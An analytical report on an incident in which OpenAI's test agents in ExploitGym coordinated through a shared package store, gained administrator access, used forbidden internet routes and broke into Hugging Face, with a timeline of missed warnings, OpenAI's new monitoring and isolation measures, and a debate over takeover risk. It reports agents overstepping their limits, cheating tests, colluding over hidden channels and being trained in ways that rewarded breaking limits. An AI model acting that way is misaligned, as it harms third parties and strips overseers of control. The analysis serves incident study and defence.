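The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a package store that did not hide one user's activity from another. OpenAI had assumed the sandboxes would keep the agents apart. It had already rebuilt the store on 6 July, after agents in an earlier run gained administrator access to it. The rebuild erased their messages and closed the route they had used. Tests resumed the next day with infeasible tasks still in the set, and within about a day agents had found another way to leave messages.

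The test measured what each agent could do alone. A trial with one agent might have revealed attempts to cheat, but it could not have shown a message board forming. Observing that would have required running many agents at once in an environment with no route to the outside world.

Supervisors had several chances to notice the problem before and after the attack.

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
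| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access | None described in OpenAI's report |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that is using the store as a message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the store unavailable, and staff find signs of administrator access | OpenAI rebuilds the store and resumes tests on 7 July |
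| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigates, stops the test and links it to the break-in on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. The June decision is the most revealing, because staff had correctly identified the message board and still let the run continue. OpenAI says that in early July, its incident response leaders did not know about the board or understand its significance.

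Stopping the agents also took time, nine days from the decision to stop them until the last one was at rest. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using the research model and closely related models, but it found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Infeasible tasks, training or weak security

The evidence is strongest for infeasible tasks as the trigger, because they account for almost everything discussed on the board. But they cannot be the whole explanation. If only 20,000 agents ran and the tasks were spread evenly among them, about 4,400 agents would have had a task that no model had ever solved, yet only about 1,200 joined the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join, so many of the others may have stopped before they found the board.

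Training may explain why the agents responded as they did. In a training run in May, an agent could not reach a file it needed and left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. In another training task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface did not allow this. The agent went outside its limits to change the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour increased during one of the research model's training runs. In that run, unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

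These findings connect the first two explanations, because training seems to have rewarded agents for breaking limits when tasks were infeasible, and infeasible tasks in the test then gave them a reason to do it again. OpenAI also thinks that training with an official collaboration tool taught its models to look for other ways to work together.

The case for training is plausible but less certain. It rests on OpenAI's review of past runs, which the company did after it knew what to look for. Neither report gives the research model's share of all the agents launched, which would help interpret its 95% share of the attackers. A direct test would be to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and give it the same tasks in a sealed environment. Outsiders cannot do this, because OpenAI has locked away the research model.

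Weak security explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried. They could not have formed this board without a shared store, or attacked another company without a route to the internet, but they might still have tried to cheat individually. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on monitoring and governance, and the June decision supports that view. Even with the same tasks, models and store, OpenAI might have prevented the attack by stopping the run in June and finding out why the agents were communicating.

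### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it is putting high-risk agents in more strongly isolated sandboxes, with several independent barriers to the internet. It has extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Severe alerts go at any hour to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is building tools to halt every run of a given test at once, and it will treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

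According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the people who designed it already knew about this attack. It needs to be tested on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, and on ordinary runs to see how often it raises false alarms.

In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. That would still not remove the problem in a very large group. If a 100-fold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and the message board started with one agent's message.

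The published plan does not mention removing infeasible tasks or giving agents a way to report them. This is surprising because infeasible tasks are the trigger best supported by OpenAI's own figures. Stronger barriers would contain agents that look for a way around the scorer, but would not remove their reason for looking.

### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of infeasible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. That combination may well be rare for a single agent, but if each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Any other agent that finds the board can then use it.

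The separate conditions were not especially rare either. Agents had used improvised message boards in training since May, and researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved generally tended to create them. In the July test, another board had appeared about five hours before the main one. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

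Others think the incident points to something much worse. One of the investigators, giving a personal view, has written that it feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking over the AI company itself. On this view, agents may be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within about six months, and could then interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. The argument relies on how quickly agents have moved from acting alone to edit a test file to working in groups of hundreds over several days.

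The July evidence supports only part of this. The agents cooperated on a large scale, passed work to other agents as their runs ended, and continued after recognising that they were out of bounds. But they rarely tried to hide from people, and their shared aim was to pass a test. Most of the attack's leaders disappeared when their runs stopped, and the attack soon faded. Investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances, so their findings cannot establish how likely a takeover is.

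Copies of a persistent model may start to work together if they share an obstacle and a way to communicate, even if each was meant to work alone. A developer could test this prediction by giving many agents a mixture of feasible and infeasible tasks in a sealed environment, and varying whether they can leave messages and whether they can report that a task can't be done. If the agents set up fewer message boards when they can report an infeasible task, the developer will have a remedy that doesn't require closing every possible channel between them.
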